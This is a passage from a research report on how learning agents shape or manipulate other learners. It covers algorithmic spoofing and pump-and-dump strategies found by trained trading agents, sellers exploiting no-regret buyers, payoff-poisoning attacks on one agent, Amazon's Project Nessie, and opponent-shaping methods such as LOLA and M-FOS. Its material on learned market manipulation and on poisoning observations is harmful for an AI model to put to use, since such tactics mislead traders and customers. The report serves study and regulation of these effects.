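$$p^b_{\text{buy-heavy}}<p^a_{\text{buy-heavy}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p^a_{\text{sell-heavy}}<p^b_{\text{sell-heavy}}$$

In words, offers to sell fill more easily than bids when the book is buy-heavy, and bids fill more easily when it is sell-heavy. The proof also assumes that offers fill more often and bids less often as the book tilts towards buyers, and that a large order can tilt the book. Under these conditions, the best strategy includes spoofing for some range of α.

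Cartea and colleagues checked the two main conditions for six large Nasdaq stocks in April 2023, with steps of 5, 1 and 0.5 seconds. Both held in every case. For Cisco, the chances of a fill within five seconds were:

| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Bid | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

Suppose a market maker wants to sell Cisco stock while the book is sell-heavy. An offer to sell has a 6.7% chance of filling in the next five seconds. If the market maker first spoofs by posting a large bid that makes the book buy-heavy, an offer in the following step has a 17.7% chance. But there is an 18.5% chance that someone accepts the large bid, which would leave the market maker with even more stock. A market maker that tolerates inventory risk, with a low α, may accept this danger, while one with a high enough α never spoofs.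 A narrower gap between the best bid and ask also makes spoofing less attractive, because trading at once costs less.

The Nasdaq result shows that an opportunity for manipulation exists, under some strong assumptions. The fill rates come from ordinary trading, and the model assumes that traders would react the same way to a book tilted by a false order. In an extension, the researchers let the large order sometimes fail to tilt the book. Their conditions still held for most stocks at failure rates of 20 to 50%, but for Cisco and Intel the limit was between 4 and 20%, depending on the length of the step. Other traders in the model also never learn to distrust large orders. García Arenas (2025) develops the same model in a thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, and acknowledges that fill rates may change as traders adapt to the algorithm.

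Spoofing persisted when Cartea and colleagues let two market-making algorithms compete and keep learning in the same simulated market. The algorithms learned to coordinate, with one or both taking advantage of the other's spoofing.

### Buying slowly and selling fast

An algorithm can also manipulate prices with real trades. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) summarises a 2020 study by Takanobu Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm searched for profitable strategies in an artificial market. Such an algorithm keeps the strategies that score best and varies them to produce new ones. It discovered a pump-and-dump pattern, buying to push the price up and then selling at the higher price. The pattern emerged through feedback with trend followers, traders who buy when a price has been rising.

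Tsaknaki and colleagues removed the other traders and replaced them with a formula. At each of T steps the agent trades an amount v, positive for buying and negative for selling, which permanently moves the price by

$$f(v)=\theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}$$

With δ below 1 this price impact is concave, meaning that a trade twice as large moves the price less than twice as far. Each trade also has a temporary cost of κv². The agent must make a round trip, starting and ending with no stock. Apart from the agent's own trades, the price moves only at random, so any expected profit must come from the way those trades move it. Writing q for the agent's holdings after each step, their formula for expected cash flow becomes

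$$\mathbb{E}[X]=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} f(v_t)\,q_t-\kappa\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t^2$$

The agent gains when it pushes the price up while holding stock and loses when it pushes the price down before it has finished selling. With concave price impact, it therefore does better by making many small purchases followed by a few large sales.

With their values of θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003, δ = 0.1 and T = 21, the agent could buy 0.2 units in each of the first 18 steps and sell 1.2 units in each of the last three. Each sale is six times as large as each purchase but moves the price only about 1.2 times as far, since 6 to the power 0.1 is about 1.2. The purchases raise the price by 0.00153 in total, and the sales lower it by only 0.00031. If impact were linear (δ = 1), the rise and fall would both be 0.00036.

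| | Concave impact | Linear impact |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from moving the price | 0.002545 | 0.000252 |
| Temporary trading cost | 0.001512 | 0.001512 |
| Expected cash flow | +0.001033 | −0.001260 |

An agent that knew the formula could calculate a good round trip directly. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested how well an agent could do without it. They trained a reinforcement learner on 500 simulated episodes, in which it saw only the time, the price and its own holdings. They compared it with a trader who knew the form of the formula but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The table shows average cash at the end of new test episodes, in ten-thousandths.

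| Random price movement | Learner | Fitted model, 500 orders | Fitted model, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |
| Intermediate (0.0030) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| Low (0.0020) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |

At high volatility, the learner's average gain was not statistically significant, and neither was the gain of a trader given the exact parameters. At intermediate volatility, the learner made a small but significant profit, while the fitted model roughly broke even with ten times as much data. At low volatility, 5,000 orders were enough to estimate the formula well, and the fitted model earned more. With 500 orders, the fitted model lost money at every volatility level, presumably because errors in its estimates made it trade far too much.

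The reward helped the learner, however. At each step the learner received S·v − κv², where S is the price, so the reward treated buying as if it brought in money. The learner bought for 20 steps and then sold everything in the last step, as the round-trip rule required. When the researchers reversed the sign, it sold first, which is equally profitable in this model. By their formula, the most a trader can earn by buying evenly for 20 steps and selling everything in the last is about 0.0005, the same as the learner's average at low and intermediate volatility. So the reward and the round-trip rule may explain much of the pattern, and the learner may mainly have had to find a suitable trade size.

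No other agent learns in this model either, because a fixed formula determines how the price responds. By the test at the start of this report, the strategy is not shaping, since no learner's updates could make it more or less attractive. In a real market, the price response comes from other traders, who would have reason to change their behaviour if someone kept exploiting it.

### Intent and the law

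The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as making a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before execution. Coscia's program fitted this definition well because he had designed it to cancel the large orders as soon as any of them began to trade. The developer of a learning algorithm like Byrd's may have asked it only to make a profit, and it is doubtful that the algorithm has intentions in the legal sense. Byrd cites CFTC guidance that reckless trading does not count as spoofing, and infers that accidental spoofing by a learning algorithm may not be a violation.

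García Arenas examines the purpose of a learned order without assuming a state of mind, by comparing the algorithm's expected reward when the large order fills and when it doesn't. If the algorithm does better when the order stays unfilled, García Arenas calls this spoofing. If it does better when the order fills, the aim is a quick round trip, in which the algorithm buys through the large bid and resells while the order book is still tilted. In Cartea and colleagues' earlier calculations for Amazon stock, with five-second steps, spoofing in the broad sense was optimal only when the market maker preferred the large order to fill. Such an order would mislead other traders, but it fits poorly with a law about intending to cancel.

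García Arenas argues that such an algorithm is doing more than making markets. In the model, at most one unit of a large order can fill, so the order earns no more immediately than an order for one unit. The algorithm would have no reason to prefer the large order if it didn't affect other traders, and the same counterfactual identifies shaping. Applying this comparison to a real algorithm would require access to its estimates of future reward. Without that access, a regulator can still compare how often large and small orders fill, as the FCA did in Coscia's case.

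A law based on an order's effect could avoid the question of intent. García Arenas notes that, outside US commodities markets, legislation does not explicitly name spoofing, and that spoofing is illegal because false orders create misleading information. A rule on that basis could cover an algorithm that has no intent, although investigators would still have to distinguish misleading orders from the many that honest traders cancel.

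Regulators can also place duties on the firms and people who build the algorithms. Cartea and colleagues point to EU rules that require firms to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour and for contributing to disorderly trading. In the US, developers of trading algorithms must register as securities traders, which brings them under the industry's conduct rules. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require several recognisers of unwanted behaviour as a good-faith precaution. Testing could also make it harder for a firm to deny intent if it saw its algorithm spoofing in a simulation and deployed it anyway.

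## Steering a learner through the payoffs it sees

A false order misleads a trader about supply or demand, but a shaper can also steer a learner with real payoffs, by making the payoff for one of the learner's actions high for a while and then low. Game theorists have worked out how much a shaper can gain this way, and the amount depends on which mistakes the learner's algorithm guards against.

### Regret and the Stackelberg value

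Suppose a learner chooses among k actions in each of T rounds. In round t the other player, called the leader here, chooses aₜ and the learner chooses bₜ, which earns the learner u(aₜ, bₜ). The learner's regret is the extra amount it would have earned from the best single action, if the leader had made the same moves:

$$\text{Regret}=\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)$$

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the leader does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews a standard example called exponential weights. It keeps a running total U of what each action would have earned so far and picks action b with a probability proportional to

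$$(1+\eta)^{U_b/h}$$

where h is the range of possible payoffs and η is the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, its regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / T).

Exponential weights is also mean-based, a term from *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). A mean-based learner rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Formally, for some small μ, the learner picks an action with probability at most μ whenever that action's total is more than μT behind another's. Many common no-regret algorithms have this property.

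The natural benchmark for the leader is the Stackelberg value, the most it can earn per round by committing to a strategy to which the learner best responds. The strategy can be a random mix of actions, and the learner is assumed to break ties in the leader's favour. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a leader can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner, under a mild condition on the game. The leader repeats the Stackelberg mix in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with vanishing regret can't choose those responses often.

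### A game in which timing pays

A leader that varies its play can sometimes do much better. Deng and colleagues use this game in their proof. The leader picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, which earns the leader 2. But if the leader commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the leader loses 2. If the leader commits to playing Down half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right, and always 0 when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

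Suppose ε is 0.1 and the learner always picks the column with the highest running total. The leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Totals at the end (Left, Middle, Right) | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

During the first half, Middle's payoffs total −500. When the leader switches to Down, Middle immediately becomes the best response, but its total takes 500 rounds to recover. Left's small lead disappears after 50 rounds, so the learner plays Right for the remaining 450. It ends with a total payoff of 0. Playing any single column in every round would not have earned it more, so its regret is zero.

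The leader never sent a false signal. It played Up only for the effect on the learner's totals, so its play counts as shaping under the test at the start of this report. If the learner's choice had been fixed, Up would never have earned the leader more than Down.

In the proof, ε shrinks as the game gets longer, and the leader's average approaches 1 per round. The figure of 900 depends on a learner that reacts sharply to small differences. Exponential weights, tuned in the standard way for 1,000 rounds, chooses more randomly when totals are close. Against this learner, the same calculation gives the leader about 260 on average, still well above the Stackelberg value of zero.

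A mean-based learner is easy to steer because its running payoff totals are enough to predict its next move. Deng and colleagues treat these totals as a position that the leader's moves change, and the leader's best strategy as a path through the space of possible totals. They left open how to compute the best path in general.

### Why swap regret protects the learner

Ordinary regret compares the learner's play only with using one action throughout. Swap regret also asks what the learner would have gained by replacing each action it used with another one, wherever it used it. If π is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, then

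$$\text{Swap regret}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a_t,\pi(b_t))-u(a_t,b_t)\big]$$

In the example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, and the leader played Down in all of them. Middle would have earned the learner 1 more each time, so the swap regret is 450, or 0.45 per round. After playing Left through the first half, a learner that kept its swap regret low could play Left for only about 50 more rounds before it had to move mostly to Middle. The leader would then lose about 900 instead of gaining 900.

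Deng and colleagues prove that a leader playing against a learner with vanishing swap regret can earn no more than the Stackelberg value per round, apart from an amount that becomes negligible in a long game. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the group where the learner played b, αᵇ is the leader's average mix of moves. If b were not a best response to αᵇ, the learner could have gained by swapping b for a better action throughout the group. Because the learner's swap regret vanishes, such groups can contain only a negligible share of the rounds. In every other group, b is a best response to αᵇ, so the leader earned what it would have earned by committing to αᵇ, which is by definition at most the Stackelberg value.

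A learner's low regret is enough to limit the leader to the Stackelberg value in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only possible swaps are to replace the first with the second, the second with the first, or both at once. Low regret rules out a large gain from either single replacement, and the gain from doing both is their sum, so the example needs a third column.

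Hartline describes a standard construction that turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. This gives the learner only limited protection, because the leader can still earn the Stackelberg value, which may leave the learner with very little.

### What the leader needs to know

So far the leader has known the learner's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) show that steering is impossible in general without this knowledge. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever algorithm the leader uses, there is a no-regret learner that keeps the leader below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the games. The learner can do this because a no-regret learner has some freedom in how it plays, which it can use to hide its payoffs.

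Steering becomes possible again if the leader knows more about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues give two cases where the leader can work out the learner's payoffs from its moves. In one, the learner has two actions and always adjusts its mix of them to raise its payoff. In the other, it uses a known type of gradient method with known step sizes. The leader uses a small share of the game to estimate the payoffs, then commits to a mix of its own actions that leaves some margin for error.

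Facing several learners is also harder. In one example from *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022), two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes, but the leader earns 1 from one outcome and 0 from the other. The leader's Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners break ties in its favour, but they can settle on the other outcome with no regret, which leaves the leader with 0. In a second example, the leader's Stackelberg value is 0 even if ties are broken against it, yet the learners cycle through three outcomes that give it −1/3 on average.

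The leader in both examples has only one action, so it could not have influenced the learners. The examples therefore show that the benchmark is too optimistic for groups, not that groups resist steering. D'Andrea proposes a lower benchmark that lets the learners' choices be correlated, as they are in the cycle. A leader can guarantee almost this much if the learners satisfy a condition close to having no swap regret.

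### Sellers who exploit a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose valuation changes at random. In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. A fixed price earns the seller at most 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

The buyer is mean-based and keeps separate running totals for each valuation. The seller lets it choose between a bid of 0, which gets nothing, and a bid of 1, which always wins. The winner pays nothing for the first 600 rounds and 1 in each of the last 600.

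| Buyer's valuation | Average gain per free round | Average loss per paid round | Keeps buying until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | round 800 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | round 1,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | round 1,200 |

The seller sells an item in every round from 601 to 800 and in half of the rounds after that, which brings in 200 + 200 = 400. The buyer overpays because its totals still include the free items. The seller can collect almost the buyer's entire valuation, which is 600 here, by offering more bids and staggering the free and expensive periods. The same scheme works for any distribution of valuations, so the seller doesn't need to know how much the buyer values the item.

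Such an auction would look strange, because the buyer has to bid more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer never does that, the seller can still gain by lowering the minimum winning bid over time. Suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins, a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 400, and winners pay what they bid. The seller earns 350. A buyer with a valuation of 1 keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, even after 1/4 starts winning, because bidding 1/4 from the start would still have earned it less in total.

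Braverman and colleagues also describe a buyer that avoids these losses. It compares its play with each fixed bid and with how it bids when its valuation is lower. This is close to swap regret, with valuations in place of actions. In the first example, the buyer with a valuation of 1/2 would see that it stopped buying at round 800 when its valuation was lower, and that doing the same would have saved it money. Against this buyer, the seller can do no better than the best fixed price, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over time.

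The setting resembles search advertising, where software often places the bids and search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most bidders on Bing behaved in a way consistent with no-regret learning. Such bidders may be exploitable, but this evidence doesn't show that any search engine has exploited them.

### Buyers who mislead a learning seller

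When the seller is learning, the buyer can act as if the product were worth less to it. Suppose the buyer values a unit at 10 and the seller's cost is 2. If the buyer refuses every price above 2.01, the seller learns to charge 2.01. The buyer gives up good deals while the seller is learning, such as buying at 5, to get a much lower price later. If the seller had stopped learning, the buyer would have no reason to refuse 5.

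In *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark*, Dawkins, Han and Xu (2021) work out the best valuation for a buyer to imitate when the seller knows nothing about the buyer in advance. The buyer always acts as if it had this false valuation, so the seller cannot tell it apart from a buyer who really does. If each extra unit costs the seller no more to produce than the last, the buyer can push the seller's profit to almost zero.

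Rising costs protect the seller. If the buyer wants x* units and c(x) is the cost of producing x, the seller's profit is

$$x^{*}c'(x^{*})-c(x^{*})$$

The seller charges the cost of the last unit for every unit it sells. If producing x units costs x²/2 and the buyer wants 4 units, the price is 4 per unit, the revenue is 16, the cost is 8 and the profit is 8. Dawkins and colleagues found that more flexible pricing reduces the seller's profit in some cases, because the seller fits its prices more closely to the buyer's false behaviour.

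This is an upper limit on manipulation. The buyer must know the seller's costs, and when costs don't rise with quantity, finding even a roughly optimal valuation to imitate can be computationally infeasible. The model also has a single buyer. Any one customer would presumably find it much harder to mislead a shop that learns from thousands.

### Rivals that set prices with learning algorithms

Two competing sellers face something like the prisoner's dilemma, with a high price as cooperation and a low price as defection. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) used that game to test how far a sophisticated player can exploit a Q-learner. The strategist knows the game and the learner's exact algorithm and sees every move, so it can reproduce the learner's estimates and plan around them. Two Q-learners playing each other cooperated 95% of the time. When the strategist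 replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because the strategist defected while getting the learner to cooperate. The discounted payoff in the replaced player's position rose from 0.1041 to 0.2051.

The learner has only two actions here, so a no-regret learner would have held the strategist to the payoff from mutual defection. But it would also have stopped cooperating, since defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round. The Q-learner can be exploited because it can end up cooperating. This is also why economists worry that such algorithms could keep prices high without any agreement. Arslantas and colleagues suggest that the risk of exploitation might discourage firms from using Q-learners in the hope of such collusion.

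Steering can also help the learner. In a three-player game where everyone had the same interests, adding one strategist raised every player's average payoff from 0.1593 to 0.2396.

A firm can also shape its rival's learning by choosing how fast its own algorithm learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms whose algorithms gradually shift towards whichever price pays more. Both algorithms always end up at the low price, so the firms compete only over the profits they earn before then. In one example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 9 and the other earns −3.

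Write x and y for the two firms' probabilities of charging the high price, and λ₁ for the first firm's learning rate. Switching to the low price gains the first firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if it is low, which averages 2 − y. Its algorithm therefore follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\,(2-y)$$

and its rival's algorithm follows the same rule with the roles reversed. The faster the first firm cuts its price, the more its rival gains from cutting too, so the rival's algorithm speeds up. If both firms start with a 90% chance of the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, the first firm does best with a rate of about 0.908. Against a rival that never changed its behaviour, faster would always be better. The slower rate is therefore shaping, but the firm chose it, and the algorithm itself is a naive learner.

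This works only if undercutting gains more against a rival with a low price than against one with a high price. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, for some payoffs that meet this condition, both firms choose moderate learning rates in equilibrium. In the opposite case, learning faster also slows the rival down, so each firm wants to learn as fast as possible. They conclude that regulators can't rely on algorithms being simple, or on prices eventually becoming competitive, to prevent high prices in the meantime. The result is theoretical, and they don't test whether firms choose learning rates this way.

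### Corrupting what one agent observes

A manipulator who can falsify the payoffs a learner observes has much more power. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, show that falsifying them for one agent can move a whole group to a different outcome. They consider a broad class of games with a single equilibrium, in which each agent sees only its own payoff. The attacker adds a correction to one victim's observed payoff each round. If the victim takes action x and its true payoff is u(x), it sees

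$$\tilde u(x)=u(x+\delta)+\Delta$$

The shift δ makes the victim's payoff appear to peak at the wrong action. The term Δ, which depends on what the other agents do, makes the false payoff equal the true one at that action.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Normally each firm produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. An attacker then shifts one firm's observations by 1.5, and the firms settle with the victim producing 2 units and its rival producing 5. When the rival produces 5, the victim's profits are as follows.

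| Victim's output | True profit | Profit it sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 |

Producing 2 looks best to the victim, and it sees its true profit when it does so. The attacker therefore has to falsify payoffs only when the victim tries another quantity, which happens less often as learning settles down. The victim's profit falls from 16 to 10, its rival's rises from 16 to 25, and customers pay 5 instead of 4. The rival adapts to the victim's lower output using data that nobody has tampered with.

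The sum of the attacker's corrections therefore grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Yao and colleagues analyse two existing algorithms, and the bound on this sum grows as T to the power 5/6 for the faster one and T to the power 8/9 for the slower one. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds are about 100,000 and 215,000. Algorithms that converge faster need less total correction to mislead, so slower learning rates make a group more tolerant of corruption.

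The attacker must know the victim's payoff function and change each observation after seeing that round's actions. A competitor could rarely do that, though someone who controlled a firm's sales reporting might. The shift that Yao and colleagues' theorem guarantees also shrinks as the number of agents grows, and is small in a market with many firms.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

The best-known possible case of a company using rivals' pricing software in this way is still before a court. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, partly over a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, quoted by GeekWire, the algorithm picked out products for which Amazon "predicts other online stores will follow Amazon's price increases." It raised those prices and kept them high when other stores followed. If they didn't, the price automatically went back down, according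 to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by PYMNTS. The complaint dates the first tests to 2010, as Insurance Journal (2023) reports, and alleges more than a billion dollars in excess profit.

Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it ran for a few years on a subset of products. Amazon says it stopped using the tool several years ago. GeekWire reports that former employees described such a problem, in which Amazon and other shops could stay at Target's sale price after the sale ended because they were still matching each other. The FTC's and Amazon's accounts are partly compatible, since a tool that can raise prices out of such a loop could also raise them further.

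No court has decided between them. The trial, before a judge in Seattle, is set to start on 29 March 2027, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree over whether to keep to a late-March start.

Even if the FTC is right about the facts, Nessie may not count as shaping. If a rival's program always copied Amazon's price, it had a fixed policy and learned nothing. Only Amazon would have learned, by testing which rivals followed, and its price increases would have been profitable even if no rival ever changed its policy. Nessie would count as shaping if the increases also taught rivals' software or managers that high prices were safe, but the published allegations don't establish that.

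A separate allegation in the same complaint fits the definition better. The FTC says Amazon used another algorithm to discipline retailers who offered discounts, and predicted that prices would rise as a result. This strategy depends on rivals learning that discounts are unprofitable.

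## Reinforcement learners that shape their opponents' updates

Most of the steering strategies in the last section came from people who had analysed the game. Researchers have also built reinforcement learners that find such strategies through training. They call this opponent shaping, even when the other agent is a potential partner. The methods differ mainly in how far ahead the shaper looks and how much it must know about the other agent.

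### LOLA and its extra term

Foerster and colleagues call their method LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). As described earlier, a LOLA agent maximises V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after the opponent's next update. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner with step size η, so that

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

If this step is small, the return after it is approximately

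$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The last term estimates what agent 1 gains from the opponent's step. Agent 1 can increase it by changing θ¹, because the opponent's step depends on θ¹. Foerster and colleagues differentiate through that dependence and arrive at the update

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

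Without the last term, this is the naive rule. That term multiplies two quantities: how much agent 1 gains when the opponent's parameters move, and how much agent 1 can redirect that movement. It is second-order because it differentiates V² twice.

### A worked example

Suppose each agent chooses a level of effort, x for agent 1 and y for agent 2, with payoffs

$$V^1=y-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2\qquad\qquad V^2=xy-\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$$

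Agent 1 benefits from agent 2's effort, but its own effort directly lowers its payoff. Agent 2 does best by matching agent 1's effort, with y = x. A naive agent 1 follows its payoff's slope of −x and reduces its effort to zero. Agent 2 does the same, and both earn 0.

For a LOLA agent, both factors in the extra term equal 1, so the slope becomes −x + η. With η = 0.5, agent 1 settles at x = 0.5 and agent 2 matches it. Agent 1 then earns 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. The table shows how the two agents move from zero effort when both step sizes are 0.5.

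| Updates so far | x | y | Agent 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.031 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.344 | 0.234 |
| In the end | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Agent 1 loses at first, because its effort lowers its reward before agent 2 has responded. If agent 2 never learned, agent 1's best choice would be x = 0, so all of agent 1's effort goes toward shaping what agent 2 learns.

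Agent 1 could earn even more by committing to a level of effort and waiting for agent 2 to match it. It would then earn x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 1, where agent 1 earns 0.5, its Stackelberg value. LOLA stops halfway because it accounts for only agent 2's next update. Raising x by 1 eventually raises y by 1, but the next update raises y by only 0.5.

The result therefore depends heavily on η. With η at 0.01, agent 1 would settle at x = 0.01 and earn about 0.01. Researchers often treat η as an adjustable setting, called the look-ahead rate, which need not equal the opponent's real step size. In this game, setting it to 1 would produce the best commitment, but setting it to 2 would produce x = 2 and a payoff of 0, no better than naive learning.

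In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, where mutual defection pays −2 a round and mutual cooperation −1, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, which averaged −1.99 each. Two LOLA agents mostly learned to cooperate with each other, as a later section discusses.

### When both agents push

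LOLA can make both agents worse off if each tries to shape the other. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, demonstrated this with two cyclists who face opposite ways on a tandem and pedal with forces x and y. Each wants to pedal forwards, but they waste effort when they push against each other. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are

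$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x\qquad\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y$$

When x + y = 1, neither cyclist can gain by changing only its own force, so naive learners that reach such a fixed point stay there. If each cyclist pedals with force 0.5, both losses are 0. But LOLA's extra term favours pushing harder, since a naive partner would respond by easing off. When both cyclists use LOLA, both push harder and neither eases off as the other expected. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, where their losses average 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant."

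Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) repairs LOLA by starting from LookAhead, an older method that only predicts the opponent's next step. SOS adds LOLA's shaping term, multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1. It reduces p when the shaping term pushes too strongly against LookAhead's direction or when the agents come close to a fixed point. In the tandem game, SOS brought the average loss back to 0. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of SOS agents cooperated about as well as LOLA pairs, while LookAhead agents mostly defected.

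The repair also prevents some shaping that would benefit the agent doing it. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, SOS can settle only at fixed points. In the effort example, the only fixed point is x = y = 0, so SOS would end there and agent 1 would lose its 0.375. SOS can steer learners towards one fixed point instead of another, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can't keep giving up reward to hold an opponent away from a fixed point.

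One possible cause of the arrogance is that LOLA treats every opponent as naive, even another LOLA agent. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tested this by training neural networks to produce a pair of updates, f₁ and f₂, that correctly anticipate each other:

$$f_1=-\alpha\nabla_1 L^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2)\qquad\qquad f_2=-\alpha\nabla_2 L^2(\theta_1+f_1,\theta_2)$$

Here α is the look-ahead rate. The resulting method stayed stable at higher look-ahead rates than LOLA. But Willi and colleagues proved that even consistent updates can drive the cyclists away from their fixed points, so the mistaken assumption about the opponent does not fully explain the problem. They also found that at a low look-ahead rate of 0.03, every method they compared ended in mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This fits the effort example, where a small η produces almost no shaping.

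Arrogance does the most harm in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in a version where a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100. Each kept driving straight, which works against most learners but not against another LOLA agent. The small-step approximation is part of the cause. In Willi and colleagues' tests at high look-ahead rates, LOLA agents crashed when they used the approximation and swerved when they calculated the opponent's step exactly. SOS agents also crashed in these tests.

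### What LOLA has to know

A LOLA agent needs the opponent's payoffs, parameters and learning rule to calculate the extra term, and a competitor would rarely reveal these. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from the opponent's behaviour in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Pairs of LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected if agents ignored colour.

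Noise is another difficulty. A computer can calculate the second-order term exactly in small games, but in other games it has to estimate the term from sampled play by multiplying noisy sums. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the share of LOLA agents that learned tit-for-tat fell from 81% with exact calculation to 66% with sampling, even though each update used a batch of 4,000 games. Large networks are also a problem, because the computation the term requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

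### Learning to shape by trial and error

Lu and colleagues avoid these problems with a method called M-FOS, which treats the opponent's whole learning process as a game in its own right. One move in this larger game is to choose a policy for the next episode of the ordinary game. The reward is the return from that episode, after which the opponent updates. The shaper maximises its total over T episodes:

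$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^1(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^2_{t+1}=f(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t)$$

The opponent's learning rule f can be anything, and the shaper never has to differentiate it. The shaper uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm or a genetic algorithm to try different ways of choosing policies, observe the totals and keep what works. In the effort example, a shaper trained over many episodes would have reason to hold x near 1 for most of them and drop it to 0 in the last, when it has nothing left to gain from agent 2's learning.

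Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS over 100 opponent updates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives average payoffs per round. The M-MAML learner chooses a good starting policy and then updates in the ordinary way.

| Opponent | M-FOS earns | Opponent earns | Opponent earns against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −1.09 |
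| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 | −1.17 |

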